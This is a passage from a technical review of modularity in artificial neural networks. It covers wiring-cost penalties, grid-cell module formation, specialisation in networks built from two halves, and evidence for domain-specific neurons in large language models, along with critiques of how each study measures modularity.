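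Liu and colleagues describe the functional clusters as interconnected, but neither measure tests this. They could have treated the clusters as modules and calculated Q from the weights between units. Q doesn't depend on position, so it would also have allowed a fairer comparison with L1 regularization. An L1 network may contain functional groups that are just as strongly connected but scattered across the grid. Rearranging its units after training to shorten its connections would reveal such groups, but Liu and colleagues don't report trying this. In feedforward networks, at least, the distance cost changes more than the layout. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, found that it made groups in the weights match groups in the activity more closely, whereas swapping units' positions did not.

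The two measures also can't distinguish separate modules from a smooth map. If function changed gradually from one side of the grid to the other, a clustering program would still divide the units into groups, and each group would occupy a compact patch. The network would pass both tests even though it had no distinct parts.

Whether BIMT networks perform better than L1 networks depends on the layout. On the two-dimensional grid, BIMT gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than L1 regularization, whether Liu and colleagues measured sparsity by the number of active units or by the total length of the connections. With the units in a line, the two methods did about equally well. The same was true on the 84 harder tasks of Khona and colleagues, where the units were also in a line. This may be because a line has less room for short connections. A unit in a line has four others within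 two steps, compared with twelve on a grid.

On the 84 tasks, which unconnected units can't solve, the functional clusters were again more compact than in shuffled networks. The spatial result therefore doesn't depend on tasks that unconnected units can solve.

Liu and colleagues suggest that BIMT could make networks easier to interpret, but they did not test this. They don't report silencing a patch of the grid to see which tasks this impairs. They also argue that anatomical modules, unlike purely functional clusters, should provide a lasting basis for future tasks. But their clusters also come from task variance, so testing the claim would require giving the trained network different inputs or new tasks.

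### A cost on distance and communication

In the same year, Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, trained networks with a different penalty. Their networks exist in three-dimensional space, and the cost of a connection depends on its weight, its length and how well the two units can communicate through the whole network. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, a follow-up from the same group, give the penalty as:

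$$\gamma\sum_{i,j}|W_{ij}D_{ij}C_{ij}|,\qquad C=e^{S^{-1/2}WS^{-1/2}}$$

$C$ is called communicability, and $S$ is a diagonal matrix of each unit's total connection strength. The exponential of a matrix $M$ is the sum $I+M+M^2/2+M^3/6+\dots$, where $M$ covers direct connections, $M^2$ covers two-step routes, $M^3$ covers three-step routes, and so on. Communicability counts every route between two units but gives long routes little weight. Dividing by the strengths keeps a few very strong connections from dominating.

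Two triangles joined by a single connection, or bridge, illustrate the effect. If all weights are 1, the units joined by the bridge have a communicability of 0.38, while connected units within a triangle have 0.57 or 0.64. For the same weight and length, the penalty on the bridge is therefore at most about two thirds of the penalty on any other connection. Although the distance term discourages long connections, the communicability term may thus help networks keep a few of them between modules.

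In the set-up Sheeran and colleagues describe, the network has 100 units fixed at evenly spaced points in a box of 5 by 5 by 4. In each trial, it receives a goal location in one of four corners for 20 time steps. After a 10-step delay, it has 20 more steps to choose whichever of two options is closer to the goal. The network therefore has to store the goal and combine it with the options. Every network in the comparison was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

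Achterberg and colleagues report that their networks became modular and "small-world". In a small-world network, a unit's neighbours tend to be connected to each other, but a signal can still get from any unit to any other in a few steps. Units with similar functions lay close together. Individual units showed mixed selectivity, which means they responded to combinations of things, such as the goal and the options. All these features are common in the primate cortex.

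When units have mixed selectivity, a module may not have a single function. Nearby units can have similar mixtures of functions, so that the network is spatially organised but no region handles only the goal or only the options. Even an accurate map of the modules might then do little to help an interpretability researcher who is looking for one subtask at a time.

Sheeran and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with each kind of penalty, gradually increasing its strength. They also trained 100 networks with each penalty on a different task, recognising spoken digits, using spiking units, which communicate in brief pulses as neurons do. In both cases, Q was higher with the spatial penalty than with L1 regularization alone.

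They report Q without comparing it with the Q of suitable random networks, but short connections alone can produce a high Q, as they do in a plain ring. Suppose that the 100 units in the box connect only to their nearest neighbours, forming a regular lattice of 235 connections with no boundaries between modules. Cutting it into eight blocks leaves 170 of the connections inside a block, and Q is about 0.72 − 0.14 = 0.58 or slightly more. Showing that training produced real modules would require a null model that keeps the tendency towards short connections, like the spatial one Itzkovitz and Alon used for the worm's motifs.

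The strengths of the connections also became more unequal. Sheeran and colleagues measured this by Shannon entropy, which is high when all connections have similar strengths and low when a few dominate. Entropy was lower with the spatial penalty than with L1, and among spatial networks, the most modular had the lowest entropy. They conclude that spatial networks develop a particular kind of modularity. Alternatively, unequal weights may have contributed to the high Q, as sparsity can, although they can't explain high Q in every network, because the modular networks trained with L1 had high entropy.

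Distance only partly explains which connections are strong. In the network that Sheeran and colleagues plotted, the correlation between a connection's length and its relative strength was −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end, so length accounted for about 18% of the variation in strength at the halfway point and 8% at the end. The correlation may have weakened partly because the task needs some longer connections. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* describes a similar sequence in networks that were compared with brain scans. Spatial organisation formed first, and the networks lost some of it as they learned the task.

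### Positions from real brains

The arrangement of units in a box is arbitrary, so later studies have used positions from real brains. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, used data on nearly 12,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. They trained eleven kinds of network on three tasks, 20 times each. Some networks used the neurons' real positions and others used an artificial grid. Some had starting weights based on how the neurons' activity was correlated.

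Three of the variants with real positions and the communicability term reached a raw Q of about 0.4 to 0.5, while weakly constrained variants stayed near 0.1. Modularity had little to do with accuracy. One of the three modular variants, which started from ordinary weights, did poorly on two of the three tasks. Among the networks with all the biological constraints, the modular variant got 91.7%, 86.5% and 94.8% of answers right on the three tasks, while a less modular one that used a different formula for communicability got 98.5%, 88.0% and 95.1%.

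Starting weights based on the neurons' activity improved accuracy the most, and real positions gave a smaller additional benefit. But the starting weights worked just as well when Shakiba and colleagues assigned them to the wrong neurons. The benefit therefore doesn't come from the match between each neuron's position and its activity, which is what anatomical modularity is about.

Real positions mattered more for predicting human brain activity. Only spatially embedded networks could predict the activity in brain scans, and they needed the true arrangement of brain regions, not just an artificial one in which nearby regions were similar. *Cortically Embedded RNNs* (2025) also places units at locations on the cortex and feeds stimuli only to the primary sensory areas. Its results suggest that penalizing wiring can lead units that work together on a task to be spread across the cortex.

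In *Paying the price for reach* (2025), networks learned a foraging task that required memory and decisions. Stronger penalties made the networks sparser and more modular, though they kept some important long connections. The paper recommends a moderate penalty, but networks of 100 or more units responded to strong penalties differently from networks of 50, so a penalty that works at one size may not work at another.

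### When distance is useful

In all these networks, distance is only a cost. Mészáros and colleagues made it useful by making it set how long a signal takes to travel between two units. They trained the networks to recognise spoken digits, a task where timing matters, and gradient descent adjusted the units' positions as well as the connection weights. Training can thus lengthen a delay by moving two units apart, although this also changes their delays to every other unit.

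When Mészáros and colleagues added a cost on long connections, modularity rose steadily with the strength of the cost. With plain L1 regularization, modularity peaked at a moderate strength. Units that received similar sound frequencies ended up close together, even though nothing in the training required this.

Whether these networks contain modules or smooth maps depends on the measure and on the strength of the distance penalty. With a weak penalty, the input weights connected different frequency bands to separate patches of the network. With a strong penalty, they connected neighbouring frequencies to neighbouring places along a continuous path. When the researchers used the units' activity instead of the weights, they found continuous paths in both cases. They say the clusters' exact functions remain unclear, which they attribute to the simplicity of the task. Silencing units revealed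 no significant difference between these networks and networks whose units had no positions.

### Sharp modules from smooth gradients

A smooth arrangement can also produce sharp modules without any training. Khona, Chandra and Fiete (2025), in *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients*, studied this in a model of grid cells, neurons that help an animal keep track of its location. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular triangular pattern across the ground. Along one axis of the brain region that contains these cells, the properties of the neurons change gradually, but the spacing of the pattern jumps from one value to another. The cells therefore form discrete modules, and it was not clear how a gradual change could produce them.

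The model builds on Alan Turing's idea that competition between neighbours can create repeating patterns. MIT's *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* gives a cheetah's spots and the ripples in sand dunes as examples. In a sheet of neurons that inhibit their neighbours, activity settles into regularly spaced bumps, and the distance between them depends on how far the inhibition reaches.

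Khona, Chandra and Fiete first made this reach increase gradually along the sheet. The spacing increased gradually too, and there were no modules. They then added a second local interaction whose reach was the same everywhere:

$$W(\Delta x;n)=W^{g}(\Delta x;\sigma(n))+W^{f}(\Delta x)$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the distance between two neurons and $n$ is the position along the sheet. The first interaction has a reach $\sigma(n)$ that changes gradually, and the second has a fixed and slightly longer reach. With both interactions, the sheet divided into a few modules. The spacing was constant within each module and jumped at the boundaries. The modules were much larger than the reach of either interaction.

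They call the mechanism peak selection. The fixed interaction favours a few spacings, and the graded one gradually shifts the advantage from one spacing to the next. Suppose two spacings are possible, and the one that grows faster from small random differences wins. If the first grows at a rate of $1-g$ and the second at a rate of $g$, and $g$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 along the sheet, the first wins wherever $g$ is below one half and the second wins everywhere else, so the smooth change in $g$ produces a sharp boundary between them.

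The exact shapes of the two interactions make little difference, and the gradient can be in the strength of the connections or the speed of the neurons instead of the connections' reach. But the fixed interaction has to reach further than the graded one. When the fixed interaction was narrower, the spacing rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern. The theory also predicts that the ratios between the spacings of neighbouring modules are close to ratios of adjacent whole numbers, such as 3 to 2 or 4 to 3. Khona, Chandra and Fiete report that this prediction fits the measured ratios better than those of earlier models.

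These modules differ from the ones that Liu and colleagues were looking for. Here the researchers chose the connections, and the network was neither trained on a task nor penalized for its wiring. The modules are functional but not structural. The connections change as smoothly across a boundary as they do inside a module, so a search for weakly connected groups would give no reason to place a boundary there. But when the researchers fed the whole sheet a signal for the animal's movement, the patterns on either side of each boundary moved independently, and each module tracked the movement on its own.

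## Networks built in two halves: whether separate wiring forces separate functions

In the grid-cell model, functions are sharply separated even though the wiring is not. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, by contrast, built networks with wiring split into two halves, trained them on a task with two obvious subtasks, and measured whether each half specialized in one of them.

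### A task that needs one bit from each half

Each half is a recurrent network in which every unit connects to every other. The main experiment used 25 units per half. One half receives a picture of a handwritten digit, and the other half receives a picture of a second digit. The network has to output the first digit if both are odd or both are even, and the second digit otherwise. For a 4 and a 7, the right answer is 7. (The networks also had to give the answer under the reverse rule, because pairs of equal digits make a single rule slightly lopsided.)

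Neither half can solve this alone, but each needs only one bit of information from the other. The half that receives the 7 has to recognise it, but all it needs from the other half is whether the other digit is odd or even. An engineer would therefore have each half recognise its own digit and send only that digit's parity across. In the main set-up, each half has its own output, and the half with the largest output value gives the network's answer. The halves can therefore influence each other only through the connections between them, or links.

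For halves of $n$ units, $n^2$ links are possible in each direction, and Béna and Goodman set the share $p$ that exists. The network then has $2n^2$ connections inside the halves and $2pn^2$ between them, so a share of $1/(1+p)$ lies inside. Chance would put half of them there, which gives:

$$Q=\frac{1}{1+p}-\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

| Share of possible links | Links each way, halves of 25 units | Links each way, halves of 100 units | Q |
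|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 625 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 18% | about 110 | 1,800 | 0.35 |
| 11% | about 69 | 1,100 | 0.40 |
| 1% | about 6 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 0.16% | 1 | 16 | 0.498 |

With two equal modules, Q cannot exceed 0.5. Reducing the links between them from 69 to one raises Q by less than 0.1, although this may cut off most of the communication. Qm would be even less informative here, because it is 1 for any $p$ below 100%. Each unit already connects to every unit in its own half, so no rewiring that preserves the degrees could make the network more modular.

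### What the measures of specialisation record

Béna and Goodman used three measures. Each starts with a number $M_{hk}$ for how strongly half $h$ relates to digit $k$, rescaled so that 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The network's score is:

$$F=\frac{1}{2}\left|(M_{11}-M_{12})-(M_{21}-M_{22})\right|$$

$F$ is 1 if each half relates perfectly to a different digit and not at all to the other. It is 0 if both halves relate equally to both digits.

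For the probing measure, the researchers freeze the trained network and train a small network, called a probe, to identify a digit from the activity of one half. With full specialisation, the probe always identifies that half's own digit correctly and identifies the other digit correctly 10% of the time, the chance rate. In a fully mixed pair, it identifies both digits equally well from either half. Suppose its accuracy is 95% for a half's own digit and 40% for the other. After rescaling, these become 0.94 and 0.33, so $F$ is about 0.61 if the results for the other half mirror these.

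The engineer's solution would have an $F$ of 0.89 rather than 1. Once a half receives the other digit's parity, only five possibilities remain for that digit, so the probe would be right 20% of the time.

The ablation measure uses one probe trained on both halves together and tests how its accuracy changes when one half is silenced. If the halves are fully specialised, silencing one reduces accuracy on its own digit to chance and leaves accuracy on the other digit unchanged. Silencing either half of a fully mixed pair lowers accuracy on both digits equally.

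The correlation measure compares a half's activity for pairs of inputs that share one digit. In a fully specialised half, activity is similar when the inputs share that half's own digit, but sharing only the other digit makes it no more similar than for any two inputs. In a fully mixed half, sharing either digit has the same effect on similarity.

These measures show where information about the digits is, not necessarily which half does which job. Even the ablation removes activity from a probe that the researchers trained afterwards, not from the network while it performs its task. The scores would fall if a half received plenty of information about the other digit, even if it never used that information. They would also be 0 if one half did the whole task alone.

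### How few links the halves must have

The halves specialised only weakly even when Q was above 0.4, which, with 25 units in each half, means fewer than about 70 of the 625 possible links between them in each direction. On all three measures, specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. Part of that sharpness arises because cutting the links from 69 to one in each direction raises Q by only about 0.1.

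The 2025 version gives no exact cutoff, but the first version, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), does. It used halves of 100 units and somewhat different measures. Scores on the correlation measure and a form of probing began to rise only when $p$ fell below 1%, which corresponds to fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible links in each direction and a Q above 0.49.

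The third measure in the 2021 study used weight masks, as Csordás and colleagues had done. The researchers trained a mask to keep the 5% of weights best for naming one digit, then counted how many of these lay in each half. This score rose earlier, but not substantially until $p$ was below about 11% and Q above 0.4. The researchers had chosen 5% so that the score would reach its maximum with the sparsest links, so its high values there partly reflect that choice. At a Q of 0.35, a network could have little or no specialisation by any of the measures.

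The two versions describe similar curves in nearly opposite terms. In 2021 Béna and Goodman wrote that "imposing structural modularity is sufficient to induce functional modularity", but added that this requires extreme sparsity. In 2025 they wrote that structural modularity "does not in general guarantee functional specialization". The later wording is a better guide for anyone who finds modules in a real network, because it applies to most of the range of Q, while the earlier wording applies to the far end.

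The high specialisation scores of the networks with the sparsest links are also less impressive than they look. Each half receives only its own digit, so it has to be specialised if almost nothing can cross between the halves. These networks had barely learned to send the single bit that the task requires. In a supplement, Béna and Goodman report that the networks were right only about 60% of the time. A network that recognised both digits perfectly and then picked one at random would be right 55% of the time, because the two digits are equal in a tenth of all pairs.

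### Correlated digits, scarce units and shared inputs

The main experiment used independent digits, but real-world features often occur together. In Béna and Goodman's example, horses tend to have green backgrounds and cars grey ones. When they made the two digits match more often, specialisation fell, and a strong correlation prevented it. The drop may partly come from how specialisation was measured. If the digits usually match, a probe can predict the other half's digit from the half's own, so unless the researchers tested it on independent pairs, the specialisation score would fall even if the halves had not changed. Specialisation was stronger when the halves received letters from two separate sets instead of digits from the same set.

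Limiting the network's resources also increased specialisation. With separate inputs, the number of links mattered most. In another design, both halves received both digits. Specialisation was much weaker there, and appeared when the halves were too small for either to recognise both digits by itself. This is better evidence of a real division of labour than the main experiment provides, because the inputs did not determine which half should handle which digit.

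Spare capacity allows duplication both here and in the networks of Csordás and colleagues, although the two results seem to conflict. Their networks kept two tasks in separate weights while they had spare capacity and shared weights when it ran out. A large network can learn addition twice, and two large halves can each recognise both digits. When capacity is too short for duplicates, networks share weights if the two jobs are the same and divide the work if they are different.

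Halves that fed a common output also specialised more than halves with separate outputs. With separate outputs, one half often produced nearly all the answers, especially when there were many links between the halves. That half then had to identify both digits, using information supplied by the other. Béna and Goodman concede that their measures miss this form of specialisation. Adding a bottleneck of five units before the output generally increased specialisation too, perhaps because the output layer then did less of the processing.

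### Specialisation that changes within a single input

Béna and Goodman also measured specialisation at every time step, using halves with separate inputs and a common output. When the pictures stayed the same and the halves had many links, specialisation dropped as soon as the halves began to communicate and then stayed level. When the researchers added fresh noise to the pictures at every step, specialisation kept falling, because each step brought new information about the digits and further communication was still useful.

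In a further test, each half received only noise until its digit appeared at a random moment. If the first digit appeared alone, both halves specialised in it, because the second half had nothing else to process. When the second digit appeared, the second half switched to it. Specialisation then declined as information crossed between the halves, and the decline was faster with 100 links than with one or ten.

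The wiring stayed the same throughout, but the function of each half depended on when the researchers measured it. Averaging over the whole input would give a middling score to a half that was fully specialised at first and mixed later.

### Reading a wiring diagram

Finding modules in a wiring diagram is a reason to test for separate functions, but not evidence that they exist. Neuroscientists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of *C. elegans*, and people who study such maps may assume that the modules have distinct functions. *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System*, for example, raises the "intriguing possibility" that the worm's structural modules have definite functional roles. But Béna and Goodman's networks have clearer modules than any brain, on a task that divides neatly in two, and the halves still mix unless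 the links between them are extremely sparse. Constable, in *Structure–function relationships across scales*, likewise argues that neuroscientists need molecular and functional information as well as structure.

The problem may be worse in larger networks. Q depends on the share of connections that cross between modules, but how much information can cross probably depends more on their number. Two halves of 10,000 units each, with 0.01% of the possible links between them, would have a Q of 0.4999 but still have 10,000 links in each direction, far more than they would need to exchange the identity of a digit. A Q high enough to guarantee specialisation in a network of 50 units may therefore not guarantee it in a large model.

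Functions can also separate when the wiring hardly separates. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, divided the units of recurrent networks into two groups without restricting the connections between them. They added a penalty on mutual information, which measures how much one group's activity reveals about the other's. One task was to separate a mixture of two chaotic signals. With the penalty alone, modularity (Q) averaged 0.38 when calculated from the correlations between units' activity and 0.013 when calculated from the weights. Adding weight decay raised the weight-based Q to 0.088 and left the correlation-based Q almost unchanged.

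Tomoda and colleagues' other task, remembering two independent bits, is less convincing on this point. The weights had a Q below 0.1 in half of the 20 runs, which they describe as functional specialisation without matching structure. But in the failed run that they show in detail, one group did nearly everything and the other produced little but noise, which keeps mutual information low without dividing the work between them. They also found that activity separated earlier in training than the weights did, and suggest that function drives structure. But the penalty acts directly on activity, so one would expect this order.

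### Imposed modules and modules that training produces

The best reply to Béna and Goodman is that they chose the boundary between the halves before training, and nothing in the training rewarded the network for keeping the two subtasks on different sides of it. If training itself removes the connections between two groups of units, presumably because the network can manage without them, the boundary is more likely to match a division in the task. The circuits that evolved under changing goals fit this account, since each of their modules computed one subtask.

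Some recent work on trained networks also supports the reply. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports that training for sparsity can produce functional modularity in networks that learn several tasks, without any modules in the design. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux (2026) made modules compete for inputs. One part of the loss rewarded sending each picture to only a few modules, and another rewarded using different modules for different pictures. Individual modules came to respond to categories such as dogs or vehicles, which Rossigneux had not assigned. Preset modules can thus specialise if the training encourages it, but specialisation is not guaranteed otherwise, as the theoretical study *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* also points out.

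Béna and Goodman acknowledge that their networks and tasks may be too simple for specialisation to emerge. They also examined only the two halves, so they could have missed specialised groups of units that span both. Q may be a poor measure of how separate two modules are, and they did not systematically try alternatives.

But modules that arise during training do not always match subtasks either. Filan and colleagues' classifiers formed clusters while memorising random pictures, and a connection cost raised Q even on a retina task without separate left and right parts. Béna and Goodman's imposed modules could have almost no specialisation at a Q of 0.35. The reply would be much stronger if modules produced by training scored high on Béna and Goodman's measures at the same Q.

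## Large language models: separate neurons for separate kinds of task

Most large language models are transformers, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. They have no preset halves, and nobody gives them a list of subtasks. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network called an MLP processes each token separately.

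In the human brain, largely separate networks support language, formal reasoning, social reasoning (about other people's beliefs and feelings) and physical reasoning. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and de Varda tested whether the hidden units of the models' MLPs, which they call neurons, show the same division. They used 46 tasks from these four domains and tested six models, each with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 1.3 to 2.5 million MLP neurons. They assigned each task to the domain whose brain network they expected it to engage, though many of the tasks have never been tested with brain imaging.

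### From a pair of sentences to a set of neurons

Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ in one detail that changes the right answer. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". To find the neurons responsible, one could let the model read "keys" but give a single neuron the activation it has for "key", see how much the preference for "are" drops, and repeat this for every neuron. That would take over a million runs for each pair. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once, from one run on each input and one calculation of slopes:

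$$\text{attribution}_i=\left(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $m$ is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and $m$ rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation. Its attribution is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so giving it the "key" activation should reduce $m$ by about 0.6. The estimate can be wrong if the slope changes between the two activations. The attribution is zero if a neuron distinguishes "key" from "keys" but has no influence on the verb, or if it strongly affects the verb but has the same activation for both inputs.

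For each task, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's attributions over all of the task's pairs and kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest totals. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

They then tested the estimates by ablation. While the model worked on one task, they replaced the activations of a different task's top neurons with the values those neurons would have had for the other input of the pair. If the two tasks rely on the same neurons, this should push the model towards the wrong answer.

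| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on same domain (points) | Accuracy lost on other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

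All six models showed the same pattern. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks from the same domain share roughly 23% of their top neurons, so even these tasks rely mostly on different neurons. Tasks from different domains share only about 6%, though random sets of this size would share just 0.1%.

Formal reasoning dominates the averages because its 20 tasks supply 190 of the 290 within-domain task pairs. If each domain counted equally, within-domain ablation would lower accuracy by about 19 points instead of 25.9. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two accuracy losses was not statistically significant.

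Han and colleagues also used a clustering program to group the tasks by their overlaps alone. The program's groups matched the four domains well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 means two groupings are identical and about 0 means they agree only by chance. But the researchers had set the program to find four groups, so the match doesn't show that four is the natural number of groups.

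### Beyond the top 0.1%

The separation depends heavily on how many neurons are included. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5% (14.1% against 10.2%). Larger sets overlap more by chance, as Han and colleagues point out, but two random sets of 5% would have an overlap of only about 2.6%, so chance explains little of the 10.2%. Ablation was also less selective with larger sets. In the one model they tested this way, ablating the top 5% lowered scores by 43 points within a domain and nearly 17 across domains.

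This probably explains an apparent conflict with Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* They studied five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and looked for each task's circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task almost by itself. Some tasks concerned the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement, and others used language for something else, such as recalling a capital city. The median overlap was 0.15 between the circuits for two form tasks and 0.11 between the circuits for a form task and a task of the other kind, so the form tasks hardly stood out as a group. They found no distinct language region at the level of neurons either.

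Hanna and colleagues included enough of the network to recover 85% of the model's performance, which took far more than 0.1% of its neurons. They also used smaller models, and their second group mixed several kinds of reasoning.

Hanna and colleagues did find a division between the two kinds of task when they ran one task's circuit on another task. On a scale where 1 is the full model's performance, the median was 0.11 between two tasks about form and 0.14 between two tasks of the other kind. Between tasks of different kinds, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. One circuit can therefore partly substitute for another without sharing many of its parts. Every circuit also included all of the model's MLPs, which the researchers call a backbone.

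Attribution patching could miss some neurons that the tasks share, because it gives a score of zero to any neuron that a task needs equally for both inputs. For example, a neuron that helps the model recognise a question might matter in all four domains but never enter any of the sets. The main ablation would also miss such a neuron, because it replaces the neuron's activation with an identical one.

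Han and colleagues partly address this with two other ablations in one model, which set the neurons to zero or to their average activation. The domains still differed, and losses across domains stayed below 1 point for each domain's neurons. But losses within domains were also much smaller. With average activations, they ranged from 1.8 points for physical reasoning to 8.0 for formal reasoning. The model therefore performs fairly well without a related task's top neurons, and much of the 25.9-point loss occurs because the main ablation gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. Both additional ablations use the same sets of neurons as the main one, so they can't reveal shared neurons that the selection left out.

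The study also leaves out attention, so it doesn't show whether the four domains are separate there too.

### Responding to a task and affecting the answer

Other studies choose neurons by their activity alone. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from brain imaging. To find units for social reasoning, they compared activity during stories about false beliefs with activity during stories about outdated photographs. For mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones. They then set the top 1% of units to zero in 11 language models and 5 models that also process images.

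Removing the units selected for a task did no more damage to that task than removing random units. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units did the most damage. Removing the mathematics units harmed social reasoning more than removing the social units did.

Jamaa and colleagues' results differ from Han and colleagues' in a way that fits the distinction Lange and colleagues drew between what drives a unit and what the unit affects. Comparing activity measures only what drives a unit, whereas attribution patching multiplies the two. Hanna and colleagues note that some units have activations up to twenty times as large as others in the same layer. Comparing activity tends to select these units, and setting them to zero can disrupt the whole model whatever their function. Jamaa and colleagues also used only ten stories of each kind, so their result is better evidence against finding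 specialised units by comparing activity than against the existence of such units.

The most active neurons differ between tasks even when a much larger share of neurons is selected. *SelectInfer* (2026) compared the most active 40% and found that different batches of prompts from the same task shared 59% to 70% of these neurons, while different tasks shared only 24% to 26%. This doesn't show that the neurons specific to a task help to solve it.

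An earlier study, *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023), did test whether groups of such neurons matter. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues examined T5, a dense transformer, in which all neurons help process every token. They identified the neurons whose activity best predicted the meaning of an ambiguous word, the truth of a factual statement or the answer to a language task. They then divided each layer into 16 groups of related neurons. About 21% of the groups contained more factual-knowledge neurons than expected by chance, compared with 6% of randomly formed groups.

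In a version with smaller groups, they added noise to about 3% of the groups, chosen for how well their neurons predicted the answers to four tasks. Accuracy fell by nearly 30 points, to about the level of guessing, but performance also fell on five tasks they had not used to choose the groups. The experiment therefore shows that these groups are important, but not that each one specialises in a particular task.

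### Shared reasoning or shared wording

Tasks in the same domain share topics as well as a kind of reasoning. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. The same four groups could therefore appear even if the neurons respond only to the topics.

Han and colleagues first reply by testing GPT-2, a much smaller model with 124 million parameters. It got both inputs of a pair right 77% of the time in language but less than 10% of the time in each kind of reasoning, where random choices would succeed 25% of the time. Its overlaps separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. They argue that if vocabulary alone produced the groups, GPT-2 should have shown them too, because it also represents the meanings of social and physical words.

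This is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-2 scored so far below chance because it usually gave the same answer to both inputs. Attribution patching is used to find neurons that carry the difference between the inputs, so there was little for it to find even if GPT-2 has separate neurons for different topics. Comparing the pairs that a large model gets right with those it gets wrong would hold everything but success constant.

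Second, they measured the similarity of the wording directly. When they grouped the tasks by prompt similarity instead of shared neurons, using four different measures, the groups matched the four domains much less closely. The best measure, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also had a higher neuron overlap after they controlled for each measure, by 0.14 standard deviations with the sentence measure and 0.38 to 0.47 with the others. Similar prompts therefore probably explain some of the overlap within domains, but not all of it.

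Prompt format is harder to rule out. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question, and Han and colleagues measured attributions at the last token of the prompt. Neurons that copy an answer from the examples would matter in all seven tasks, regardless of the physics involved. Three of the social tasks also begin with two solved examples. If format matters, these three should overlap with the physical tasks more than the other six social tasks do. This would be easy to check with the existing data.

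### No energy cost, but no wiring diagram either

The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and active neurons account for much of this. If each kind of task has its own neurons, fewer have to be active at once, so specialisation could have evolved to save energy. But language models also develop separate neurons for separate kinds of task, even though their loss doesn't penalise active neurons. Han and colleagues conclude that specialisation doesn't require pressure to save energy.

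If the language models really are specialised, they show that specialisation doesn't require pressure to save energy, since one example without that pressure is enough. Earlier networks, such as the one that learned to recognise both faces and objects, were already evidence for this. Saving energy may still have contributed to specialisation in the brain.

The researchers explain this separation as a way to avoid interference. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may require grammar, logic, and an understanding of both people's motives and the path of a bullet at the same time. If the same neurons handled everything, these computations could disturb each other, and learning about one subject could overwrite what the model had learned about another. This explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it because it does not vary the amount of interference.

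The inference also applies only to functional modularity. A penalty on connections made the wiring of evolved networks more modular, but Han and colleagues did not measure wiring. In an ordinary transformer, which is not trained to have few connections, each neuron adds its output to a running total that all later layers take as input. Neurons from different domains can therefore influence each other even if the domains share no neurons. The top neurons for the four domains lie in much the same middle and late layers, though language also has many in the early layers. One could use the models' published weights to test whether neurons from the same domain affect each other more strongly than neurons from different domains.

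A spatial objective may produce similar specialisation. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model trained this way that developed units selective for language, difficult arithmetic and social reasoning. Selectivity for social reasoning was again weak. The social units' responses to social and non-social stories differed by 0.15 standard deviations, while the arithmetic units' responses to their two conditions differed by 0.54.

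### Overlap before any training

Han and colleagues examined only trained models, although the word "emerges" in their paper's title suggests that training created the overlaps. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained a model with 410 million parameters from scratch and applied attribution patching at every step. They followed 14 tasks and kept the top 1% of neurons (983) for each.

Before the first training step, when all the weights were still random, two of the tasks already shared 15.3% of their top neurons. Chance would give 1%, but Li and Li use a stricter baseline of 4.2%, the average overlap between each of the two tasks and a third, closely related one after one step of training. The initial overlap was 3.6 times this baseline.

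The two tasks are nearly identical. Both require the right form of a noun, which is regular in one task ("that boy" or "those boys") and irregular in the other ("that axis" or "those axes"). In both, the prompt ends with the word that changes, and Li and Li measured attributions at that word. Even a random network will tend to respond to the same change with the same neurons.

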